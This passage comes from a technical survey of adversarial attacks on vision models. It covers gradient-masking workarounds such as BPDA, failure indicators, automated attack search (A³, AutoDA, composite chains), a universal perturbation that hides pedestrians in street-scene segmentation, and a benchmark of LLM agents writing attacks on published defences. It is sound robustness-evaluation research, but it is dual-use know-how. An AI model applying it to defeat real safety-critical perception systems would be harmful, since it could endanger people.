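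A defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 1/7 before classifying the image. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 4/7, or about 0.571. Such a small change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. Athalye and colleagues solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model normally to get its output, but when computing the gradient, replaces the rounding step with a similar function that has a useful derivative. Rounding leaves an image roughly unchanged, so the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input. If g is the defence and f the classifier, the attacker then approximates the gradient of f(g(x)) by the gradient of f at the point g(x).

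In the example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.571 and applies it to 0.52. If the gradient points towards a darker value, the attacker's steps lower the value until it falls below 0.50, and the defence then rounds it to 3/7, or 0.429. The attacker has changed the value by little more than 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255, but the classifier's input has changed by 0.14. BPDA steps are slightly inaccurate, so the search usually needs more of them. Using the approximation to compute the defence's output as well works much worse or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

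For randomized defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, using the expectation-over-transformation method described earlier for printed objects. For a defence that first cleans the image, the attacker can change variables to search only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the long cleaning computation.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of whose developers claimed white-box robustness. Seven had obfuscated gradients. Within the budgets those developers had set, the new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

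The paper also lists signs that a gradient search is failing. A single-step attack may succeed more often than a multi-step one, a black-box attack may succeed more often than a white-box one, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. Allowing much larger perturbations may not raise the success rate. The clearest sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation's size, since the attacker could then replace the image with one from another class.

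### Six indicators of a failed attack

A search can also fail on an ordinary model because of errors in the attack's settings or code. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the last image of the search, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. The line in the pseudocode that keeps the best result prevents this. Another common error is stopping too early. Two published defences had been tested with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

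Extra random starts can also make an attack less effective when model evaluations are limited. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's version of APGD used five random starts by default, while the original used one. Under a fixed limit, the restarts used up the evaluations before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets, and it did far worse than the original.

Pintor and colleagues turned six such failures into automatic checks.

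| Failure | The indicator triggers if | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| Lost success | The last image doesn't fool the model but an earlier one did | Return the best image |
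| Search not finished | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
| Poor surrogate | The image fools the surrogate but not the victim | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Search stuck | An attack with no size limit fails | Change the loss |

The first two checks use a small sample of images and come before the full attack, because a bad gradient would make the rest of the test pointless. Pintor and colleagues then repeated the tests of seven published defences, fixed the problems the indicators flagged, and also ran APGD with both cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) as losses. The table gives the robust accuracy on 100 images per model.

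| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Keeping only the strongest activations | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of varied networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
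| Rejecting unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Some repairs were trivial. The ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 0% when Pintor and colleagues used 100 steps instead of 10. The original attack on the detector followed raw gradients, which were tiny, so the repaired attack normalised its steps and took more of them. The original test of JPEG compression used DeepFool perturbations computed on the network without the compression. These rarely worked once compression was added, because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary. The repaired attack used BPDA to handle the compression and optimised for high-confidence errors.

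Neither version of APGD was reliable by itself. The cross-entropy version failed on the distilled network because of the vanishing gradient explained earlier. The DLR version failed badly on the detector because the search could not get past the model's option to reject an image.

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had already shown that their tests were wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators catch known mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how often they would give false alarms, because only two image classifiers in the comparison had sound tests. These were an undefended network, with a robust accuracy of 0%, and an adversarially trained one, with 48%. No indicator triggered for either.

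Six more recent defences are harder to judge. In all six, the check for a stuck search triggered under both versions of APGD. With no size limit, the attacks failed on between two and five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues call these robustness tests unreliable. The failures prove that the search can get stuck, since adversarial examples certainly exist when there is no limit. But they don't show whether the search also misses perturbations within 8/255, or how far the measured accuracies of 47% to 90% would fall under a better attack. Even when a test triggers none of the indicators, a stronger attack may still exist.

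## Building new attacks by exchanging parts

If an attack is an optimisation problem with a search method, a researcher can make a new attack by replacing one part of an old one. Assion and colleagues proposed doing this systematically and called the approach the "attack generator". They argued that researchers were publishing attacks one at a time, each for a fixed threat model, and that most developers were testing their defences against an arbitrary handful of these attacks. They wanted researchers to publish new parts instead, because each new part can be combined with every compatible existing part.

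### Three measures and one objective

To build an attack this way, the designer writes three functions. The specificity measure scores how the model's output for one image compares with the output the designer wants, the scope measure combines these scores over all the images, and the imperceptibility measure scores how noticeable δ is. These functions form the objective introduced earlier, which the designer pairs with a search method.

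A measure can be any function that returns a number. An attacker who wants to evade a detector of adversarial examples can use the detector's output, 0 or 1, as the imperceptibility measure. Like a class label, this output has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to use the detector's raw score instead, if it has one, or sample perturbations at random.

The taxonomy lists four kinds of specificity, three of scope and four of imperceptibility. With one measure for each kind, these combine into 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 objectives, and another imperceptibility measure would add 12. Some of the 48 would be nearly the same or very hard to optimise, so the count is only a rough guide to how many useful attacks the method can produce.

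### A penalty or a limit

The penalised form of the problem minimises L(δ) + γ · ‖δ‖, where L(δ) is the average loss, and the constrained form minimises L(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Assion and colleagues say that with a suitable γ the two forms give "similar, or sometimes even the same, solutions". They don't prove this, and it is only partly true for deep networks.

Every exact solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained problem for some budget. Suppose δ* has the lowest penalised total, and set the budget ε to the size of δ*. Any other perturbation within this budget has a penalty no larger than that of δ*. If it also had a lower loss, its total would be lower than that of δ*, which is impossible.

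The reverse does not always hold. Suppose an attacker can only make changes of size 0, 4 or 8, in units of 1/255, and the lowest loss at these sizes is 1, 0.7 and 0 respectively. The table shows the loss plus the penalty for three values of γ, and for a penalty on the square of the size.

| Size | Lowest loss | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.15 | Squared size, γ = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
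| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

With the ordinary penalty, the best size jumps from 8 to 0 when γ passes 0.125. No value of γ makes 4 the best size, although the problem with a size limit of 4 has a solution. This happens because the loss falls slowly at first and then quickly as the size grows. If the loss at size 4 were 0.4 instead of 0.7, any γ between 0.1 and 0.15 would make 4 the best size. In this example, penalizing the squared size would also make 4 the best size for some values of γ.

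When L is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, the lowest loss never falls slowly and then quickly as the budget grows, so every budget has a matching γ. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so some budgets may have no matching γ. Carlini and Wagner observed that a target's probability hardly moves at first and then rises sharply, which is the kind of curve that causes this problem.

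In practice, searches also stop before they reach the exact minimum. A penalty pulls δ towards zero at every step, while a limit has no effect until δ reaches it, so the two searches can end at different values of δ even when their exact solutions agree. The same γ also produces changes of different sizes on different images, which makes a penalty awkward for testing a model at a fixed budget such as 8/255. The choice between a penalty and a limit is therefore best treated as another exchangeable part.

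### The segmentation attacks that served as the starting point

Assion and colleagues' worked example uses the attacks from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017). The attacks targeted FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, which was trained on the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset. The search for the universal perturbation took 60 steps. Each step averaged the gradient over the training images, moved every colour value by 1/255 in the direction that lowered the loss, and clipped the result to the L∞ budget.

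The static target was the segmentation of one arbitrarily chosen street. For the dynamic target, Metzen and colleagues removed the pedestrians from the network's output for each training image and filled the gaps with the nearest remaining labels.

The dynamic attack needed further adjustments, the most important being a weight of ω on the loss at pedestrian pixels and 1 − ω elsewhere. At ω = 0.9999, each pedestrian pixel counts 9,999 times as much as a background pixel. The loss also excluded any pixel that already had the target label with a probability above 0.75, to concentrate the search on the remaining pixels. The perturbation repeated one 512 × 512 pattern across the 1,024 × 512 image, which halved the number of values to find and made the attack less likely to overfit the training images.

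The table gives the results on images that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbation.

| Budget | Static: pixels with the target's label | Dynamic: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic: other pixels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5/255 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10/255 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20/255 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

Part of the static score probably doesn't come from the attack, because most street scenes already have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. The dynamic attack hid nearly all pedestrians at 10/255, but it also changed the predicted class of about one background pixel in seven. Metzen and colleagues thought a person looking closely at the patchy output would probably become suspicious.

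The perturbations carried over to CamVid, a similar collection of street scenes, where the dynamic attack hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels. They carried over less well to another network, PSPNet. The static perturbation reduced the overlap between PSPNet's output and the correct segmentation from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the street scene the attacker wanted was only 9.5%.

### Exchanging the target, then the norm

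Assion and colleagues derived two new attacks from the dynamic one and tested them on ICNet, a fast segmentation network that they trained themselves.

| Part | Original dynamic attack | Enlarged pedestrians | Flow field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted output | Pedestrians removed | Pedestrians enlarged | Pedestrians removed |
| Images used | 1,700 | 1 | 1 |
| Imperceptibility | L∞ limit, usually 10/255 | L∞ limit of 15/255 | Penalty on total variation |
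| Contents of δ | Three colour changes per pixel | Three colour changes per pixel | Two shifts per pixel |
| Effect of δ | Added to the image | Added to the image | Moves the pixels |

To enlarge the pedestrians, the attacker needs to change only the target and can keep the same loss, limit and search. The attacker again starts from the network's own output, but now extends the pedestrian labels over neighbouring pixels. Assion and colleagues did this with an ordinary image-resizing function, set to copy the nearest label instead of averaging labels, since the average of labels 11 and 13 is 12, an unrelated class. In the sample images, ICNet's output shows a pedestrian larger than the real one.

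Exchanging the norm for the flow-field penalty described earlier is less tidy. The problem becomes

minimise (1/N) Σ loss(F(T(xᵢ, δ)), tᵢ) + γ · TV(δ),

where T moves the pixels of image xᵢ along the flow field δ, tᵢ is the wanted output and TV is the total variation. To change the imperceptibility measure, the designer also had to change what δ contains, how it acts on the image, and whether its size is limited or penalised. The old step rule no longer fits either, because signed steps and trimming suit an L∞ limit on colours. The new search has to follow gradients through the pixel movements. In practice, then, replacing one of the three measures can mean rewriting half of the attack.

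The evidence for both new attacks is a set of sample images, in the main text and an appendix, without success rates. Each perturbation was computed for a single image, which is far easier than finding one that works on most street scenes. The examples show that the parts can be exchanged and that the resulting attacks can work, but not how often they succeed or whether universal versions exist.

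Assion and colleagues also leave the weight ω out of their analysis and write the loss as a plain average over pixels. In tests by Metzen and colleagues, the unweighted loss hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels, compared with 92% at ω = 0.9999, so someone who assembled the attack from the published list of parts would get the weaker version.

*The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) later reported that removing a class with the nearest-neighbour method left the other classes completely intact. It also showed universal perturbations made with another method against ICNet, but again on only a few sample images.

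### Software that combines whole attacks

Designers can also let software choose the parts. Researchers usually compare such software with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite of four fixed attacks: FAB, Square Attack and two versions of APGD. A test image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, instead connected attacks in a chain, so that each starts from the image the previous one produced. Each place in their L∞ version can hold one of six attacks or an option to do nothing. With eight possible budgets and eight possible step counts, there are 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 settings for each place and about 90 million possible chains of three. If the combined perturbation exceeds the overall budget, the program shrinks it before the next attack starts.

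A genetic algorithm searched this space. It kept a population of chains, mixed and altered the better ones, and favoured chains that fooled the model on many images with few gradient computations. The search took three GPU-days. The best chain it found reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to 49.18%, compared with 52.09% for the best of 100 random chains.

Mao and colleagues then reused the chain, without a new search, on six other defended models. Across all seven, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.68 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The gain was small, but the chain needed 800 gradient computations per image, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack. On two ImageNet models, the gain was about two percentage points.

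The effect was much larger without an overall limit on the perturbation. Two defences for a bird-or-bicycle classifier withstood image corruptions, rotations and a sampling-based attack almost perfectly when the attacks came one at a time, but their accuracy fell to around zero under a chain of such attacks. One chain the search found against a CIFAR-10 model applies artificial fog twice and then the sampling-based attack. With no limit on the combined change, such a test is fair only if people can still recognise what the picture shows.

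A genetic search normally ends with a single best candidate, which is not ideal for someone who wants a varied set of attacks. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that instead keep the best candidate for each kind of behaviour. Researchers have already used these methods to find prompts that cause different failures in AI systems.

DASH, the method by Nafi and colleagues that averages the images from ten attacks, blends attacks where Mao's method selects them. In each round, the new image is

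w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁,

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the attacks' outputs, x₁₁ is the unchanged input to the round, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. With three rounds there are 33 weights to find, compared with 3,072 colour values in a small image. Gradient descent adjusts them over 100 passes through training images, and the attacker then uses the same weights on new images. Weights from one model worked almost as well on others, even across datasets.

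If every perturbation in the mixture stays within a norm limit, their average does too. But an average of successful perturbations may not succeed, since two that push an image in opposite directions cancel out.

On one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, the strongest single attack, Carlini and Wagner's, already succeeded on every image. DASH did better when a defence first cleaned the image. Against a learned purifier, for example, DASH succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. DASH's images can still fool the model after some cleaning because it is trained to keep lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, while Carlini and Wagner's loss stops doing so once the label changes. DASH took about one second per image, roughly nine times as long as Carlini and Wagner's attack.

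Adding a second round raised the success rate, averaged over tests with and without cleaning, from 51.9% to 99.5%. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to escaping from poor local solutions. A simpler explanation is that two rounds allow a larger change. Each L∞ attack in the mixture may move a colour value by up to 7/255, and DASH has no step like Mao's that brings the total back within one budget. If every round measures its limit from the image it receives, three rounds could move a value by as much as 21/255. The similarity score SSIM did fall from 0.985 to 0.946 with the second round. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison at a fixed total budget.

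### Fitting an attack to a particular defence

Combining finished attacks helps little if none of them suits the defence. Experts usually deal with this by hand: they study the defence, remove or replace the component that blocks the gradient, and change the loss. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool called A³ that automates much of this trial and error. Its search space has three groups of parts:

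- **Changes to the network.** The tool can delete a layer whose input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA, the gradient approximation described earlier.
- **Attacks and their settings.** There are eight attacks, with options such as the number of steps, random starts, and averaging over random draws.
- **Losses.** The tool varies the formula, whether the attack has a target class, and whether the loss uses logits or probabilities.

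A³ starts by trying every possible change to the network with one default attack, and keeps the best change. It then tests 64 attack combinations against the modified network on 100 images, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose which settings to try next. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and tests again, repeating this until one attack remains. It then searches for a second attack that works on the images where the first one failed, and then for a third. An image counts as a success only if it fools the original model.

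Yao and colleagues tested A³ on 24 defended CIFAR-10 models. They added BPDA to AutoAttack as well, because its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on some of the models. The table shows five results.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, A³ | Minutes, AutoAttack | Minutes, A³ attack | Minutes, A³ search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 226 | 761 |
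| Keeping only the strongest activations | 19.82% | 11.11% | 49 | 22 | 189 |
| The same with adversarial training, longer time limit | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |
| JPEG compression and distorted output scores | 15.27% | 5.24% | 261 | 79 | 746 |
| Detector, eight attacks in sequence | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |

On ten of the 24 models, A³ found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images compared with AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well as AutoAttack, and the paper describes its attacks as typically twice as fast. That comparison excludes the time A³ spent searching for attacks, and with search time included, A³ took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 models.

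The fourth row best shows the tool's purpose. Without the compression and the distorted scores, the network had a robust accuracy of 5.15% under AutoAttack, so the additions seemed to triple its robustness. When A³ deleted the layer that distorted the scores, almost all of the improvement disappeared. A³ changed the result by at most 0.08 points for the five models that relied on refined adversarial training. These models don't hide their gradients, so an adaptive attack had nothing to remove.

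Comparisons with experts' attacks were mixed. For the detector, the best handmade combination left a robust accuracy of 31.6%, while A³ left 39.5% with three attacks and 26.9% with eight. On another model, the known solution was NES, the sampling method described earlier. Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search space to test whether A³ could find a substitute. It found one that left 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for NES. Against a different detector, A³ selected a weak version of PGD because stronger attacks produced suspiciously confident errors. That attack left 3.07%, whereas an expert's attack had left 0%.

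A³ can only recombine the parts its designers put in. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and expect people to keep inventing new parts. Adding parts need not slow the search much, though. When they made the search space four times as large, A³ took 1.5 times as long to find equally strong attacks.

### Building an attack from arithmetic

In *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021) used much smaller parts. Their system, AutoDA, searches for attacks that use only the model's output label. It keeps the outline of Boundary Attack, described earlier, but replaces the function that proposes the next image with one built from a set of ten operations, such as adding two vectors, multiplying a vector by a number, or computing a length.

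The rule receives the original image x₀, the best adversarial example so far x, and a vector of random noise n. A rule similar to Boundary Attack's could look like this:

```
v  = x₀ − x              (the way back to the original)
u  = v / length(v)
t  = n − (n · u) u       (noise with no movement along u)
x′ = x + a·t + b·v       (a sidestep, then a small step back)
```

The numbers a and b are step sizes, which the outline adjusts during the search.

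Most random programs of this kind are useless, so AutoDA filters them before running any slow tests. It discards programs that ignore one of the three inputs, and programs that fail to bring the image closer to the original in any of ten trials. The remaining programs attack tiny networks, each of which distinguishes between only two CIFAR-10 classes. One ordinary graphics card can run more than 60,000 images per second through such a network. Random search was enough to find good rules under these conditions.

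Fu and colleagues report that the best rules matched or beat the leading label-only attacks on full-sized CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, including defended ones. The rules also shared sequences of operations with attacks that people had designed, which is some evidence that those designs were sensible. But because the outline was fixed, the search could not have produced an attack that works differently, such as HopSkipJump.

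*L-AutoDA* (2024) keeps the same outline but has a language model write the missing function. An evolutionary search tests the resulting programs and uses the better ones to develop the next generation.

### Language-model agents against published defences

A language model could in principle do the expert's whole job, including reading the defence's code and working out what blocks the gradient. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 75 defences. Twenty-four came from a self-study course that presents known defences in short, clean code. The other 51 were research code as published. To find these 51, the team filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code, but could not get most of them to run after a few hours of work.

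An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed L∞ budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on clean images. Asking a model for attack code never worked. When the model could see error messages and rewrite its attack code up to 30 times, it broke at most three defences. Carlini and colleagues then divided the work into the four stages a human expert would follow, and gave the agent tools for reading files and running programs.

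The table shows how many of the 51 research defences passed each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Many gradient steps (PGD) | 5 | 3 | 11 |

The agents failed most often at the first step, getting a defence to run in a usable form. Even the best agent could not do this for 20 of the defences. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The later failures were closer to the problems human researchers have. When a defence hid its gradients, the agent often took gradient steps that made no progress and never found the cause.

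Clean code made the task much easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises, but only 6 or 9 of the 51 research defences (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the research defences. The cost was low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

The scoring rule makes a perfect result unlikely for any attacker. The benchmark includes TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 85.4%, and a successful attack has to bring that below half, or 42.7%. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, no attack brought a TRADES model below 51%. Some of the agents' recorded failures are therefore against a defence that also withstood every attack in that comparison.

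All the models in the test date from 2024 or early 2025, when coding agents were improving quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that scores on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. The models' success rates are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do, particularly because so many of the failures were ordinary programming problems.

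## Which parts make an attack stronger

A tool such as A³ can find an attack that works, but its result doesn't show which part made the difference. Researchers can test this directly by swapping one part, keeping the rest and measuring again. Sheatsley and colleagues did this on a large scale by building every combination of a fixed set of parts. Cinà and colleagues instead ran other people's implementations of complete attacks, all under the same limit on computation. The two studies' findings seem to conflict on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps.

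### 576 attacks from six parts

Sheatsley and colleagues divide a gradient-based attack into a "surface", which turns the model's gradients into a direction, and a "traveler", which moves the image in that direction.

| Layer | Part | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner loss, DLR, or simply the correct class's logit |
| Surface | Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
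| Surface | Norm of the step | L0, L2 or L∞ |
| Traveler | Random start | Yes or no |
| Traveler | Change of variables | Yes or no |
| Traveler | Optimiser | Plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's rule, or FAB's rule |

A saliency map is a formula that combines the gradients of several class scores into one direction. JSMA's map, from the early L0 attack by Papernot and colleagues, favours pixels that push the correct class's score one way and the other classes' scores the opposite way. DeepFool's map points towards the nearest estimated decision boundary.

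Combining the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks. Eight were already known (JSMA, DeepFool, FAB, BIM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two versions of APGD), and nobody had tried the other 568.

The researchers ran each attack for 1,000 steps, in ten trials, and counted any wrong label as a success. They used seven datasets, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained model. Only three contain images, all of them small: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The other four describe websites, network traffic or computer memory in 41 to 58 numbers per example. The study is therefore better evidence about attacks on small models in general than about attacks on modern vision systems.

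### Comparing an attack with the best of all the others

To rank the attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, a theoretical attacker who has run all 576 attacks and, for each budget, picks the one that leaves the model with the lowest accuracy. An attack's score is the area between its accuracy curve and the ensemble's, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Budget | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B | Accuracy under the ensemble |
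|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 5% | 5% |

A's gaps total 55 percentage points and B's total 30, so B ranks higher. An attacker limited to a budget of 0.1 should still choose A. In the real experiment, no single attack matched the ensemble at every budget.

The budget can also include computing time:

budget = ‖δ‖ₚ + θ · time.

With θ = 0, only the size of the perturbation counts, as in most research. With θ = 1, a perturbation of size 0.12 that took 0.2 units of time gets a total penalty of 0.32. The researchers varied θ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Counting time makes sense for an attacker who must act quickly, but the sum combines two different kinds of quantity, and a faster computer would change their relative weight.

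### Half the budget of the Carlini–Wagner attack

Sheatsley and colleagues measured the smallest budget at which each attack reduced an ordinary MNIST model's accuracy below 1%. They scaled the budgets to run from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Best known attack | Budget | Best new attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | JSMA | 0.17 | DLR, no saliency map, Adam | 0.10 |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.24 | DLR, no saliency map, APGD's optimiser | 0.12 |
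| L∞ | APGD with DLR | 0.24 | Cross-entropy, DeepFool's map, APGD's optimiser | 0.22 |

None of the three winners uses a random start or a change of variables. In L2, 68 new attacks did better than Carlini–Wagner. In L∞, the known attacks were already close to the best. All these budgets are large (0.22 in L∞ is about 56/255) because the attack has to succeed on nearly every digit.

Changing one part at a time turns the Carlini–Wagner attack into the L2 winner, and the full ranking gives the budget at each step. Dropping the change of variables reduces the budget from 0.24 to 0.17. Replacing Adam with APGD's optimiser then reduces it to 0.14, and replacing the loss with DLR reduces it to 0.12. But replacing the loss before the optimiser raises the budget from 0.17 to 0.22. The next table gives budgets for all 16 pairs of loss and optimiser in L2, without a saliency map, random start or change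 of variables. "Never" means that accuracy stayed at 1% or more.

| Loss | Plain steps | Adam | APGD's rule | FAB's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Never | 0.21 | Never | Never |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Never |
| Correct class's logit | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 | Never |
| DLR | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | Never |

DLR is the best loss with APGD's optimiser and the worst with Adam, so the best loss depends on the optimiser. Cross-entropy reached the goal only with Adam. The vanishing gradients described earlier may partly explain this, but they can't fully explain it, because a gradient of exactly zero would have stopped Adam too.

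In the main result, the winning attack needed half the budget of Carlini–Wagner, but the comparison used a weakened version of Carlini–Wagner. Sheatsley and colleagues fixed that attack's weight c at 1 instead of searching for the best value, since the search would have made it far slower than the other attacks. The drop from 0.24 to 0.17 is better evidence, because c was 1 in both cases.

Some good attacks also score poorly under the 1% threshold. DeepFool and FAB reduced accuracy steeply with a very small budget, but they count as failures because they never got it below 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues call this "race to 0 % accuracy" a poor measure and rely on the area score for the rest of the study.

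### What 1,690 comparisons say about single parts

Each statistical test compares two options for one part of an attack under one condition, such as a dataset, a threat model or a particular choice of another part. It uses pairs of attacks that differ only in that part to determine which option usually comes closer to the ensemble. Of 1,690 tests, 1,536 passed a strict threshold for significance.

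| Part | Most successful option | Significant tests it won |
|---|---|---|
| Change of variables | Leaving it out | 86 of 86 |
| Starting point | Random start | 51 of 83 |
| Saliency map | None | 131 of 187 |
| Norm of the step | L∞ | 163 of 205 |
| Loss | Correct class's logit | 224 of 472 |
| Optimiser | Adam | About half of 503 |

The last two rows look weaker than they are. Four options form six pairs, and each option belongs to only three of them, so no option can win much more than half the tests. With 84 conditions there are 504 possible tests of optimisers, and Adam takes part in 252 of them, so its 50% share means it won almost every test it took part in. Plain steps won 33% and APGD's rule 16%, as would happen if the options always ranked in the same order, with Adam first, plain steps second, APGD's rule third and FAB's rule last.

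The p-values are extremely small, often too small for the computer to represent, but they are only evidence that a difference is consistent within this experiment. Because the tests reuse the same seven datasets and a handful of models, they can't show that the difference would hold on other data.

The study's clearest result is that the change of variables made L∞ attacks much weaker. Adding it to BIM raised the budget on MNIST from 0.28 to 0.97. Part of the reason may be that digit images are mostly pure black and white, where the tanh curve that turns the search variable w into a pixel value is almost flat. Moving w from 0 to 0.1 changes a pixel by 0.05, but moving it from −3 to −2.9 changes the pixel by only 0.0005. A sign step moves every w by the same amount, so it barely changes most of the image. Carlini and Wagner designed the change of variables for an attack without sign steps,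 so the result is a reason not to add it to other attacks, and a weaker reason to remove it from their own.

Random starts helped in most tests, but the benefit depends heavily on the norm. In L2, the eight best attacks on MNIST form four pairs that differ only in the random start, and the two attacks in each pair needed the same budget to two decimal places. In L0, a random start changes many pixels at once, which uses up most of the budget before the search begins. Adding one to the best L0 attack raised the budget it needed from 0.10 to 0.60.

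### Rankings that don't carry over

A ranking is useful to a tester only if it holds for models the researchers didn't try. Sheatsley and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Rankings carried over fairly well between threat models with the same norm, but not from one norm to another. Giving more weight to computing time changed the order in L0, changed it gradually in L2 and hardly changed it in L∞. L∞ rankings barely differed between digits and clothing, or between the two collections of network traffic. The CIFAR-10 ranking was unlike that of any other dataset under every norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to its 3,072 inputs per image, about four times as many as in the next largest dataset. If they are right, the MNIST results above may be a poor guide to ImageNet, where images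 are about fifty times larger than in CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training changed the rankings even more. When attacks were ranked under an L2 budget, ignoring time, the ten best on the ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Choosing attacks by their performance on the undefended model was therefore worse in this case than choosing ten at random, which would give a median rank of about 288.

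Most single comparisons were more stable, and only 334 of 1,690 shifted by ten percentage points or more. The largest shift was for the loss on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy beat DLR in 51% of pairs on the ordinary model and 96% on the robust one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attack works better when it uses the same loss as the adversarial training, which here used PGD with cross-entropy. That is plausible, but the CIFAR-10 training lasted only three passes through the data, so this model may not represent well the stronger defences that researchers usually test.

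### Finished attacks under one limit

Cinà and colleagues started from a complaint about how researchers introduce new attacks. Each paper reports that its attack beats the older ones, but uses its own models, settings and amount of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 of them on four ImageNet models. (The paper's total of 815 experiments doesn't match these counts, which give 510 and 140.)

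AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image. A typical attack step uses one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so a typical attack gets 1,000 steps. AttackBench enforces the limit without changing the attack's code by wrapping the model in a program that counts passes. Once the limit is reached, the program returns the correct label and a gradient of zero. It also keeps the best adversarial example found so far.

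AttackBench compares fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks by searching for the smallest budget at which each fixed-budget attack works. The search splits the 2,000 passes across ten rounds, so each round gets about 200 passes, enough for about 100 steps.

The score, called optimality, also compares an attack with the best of all the others:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − area of the best).

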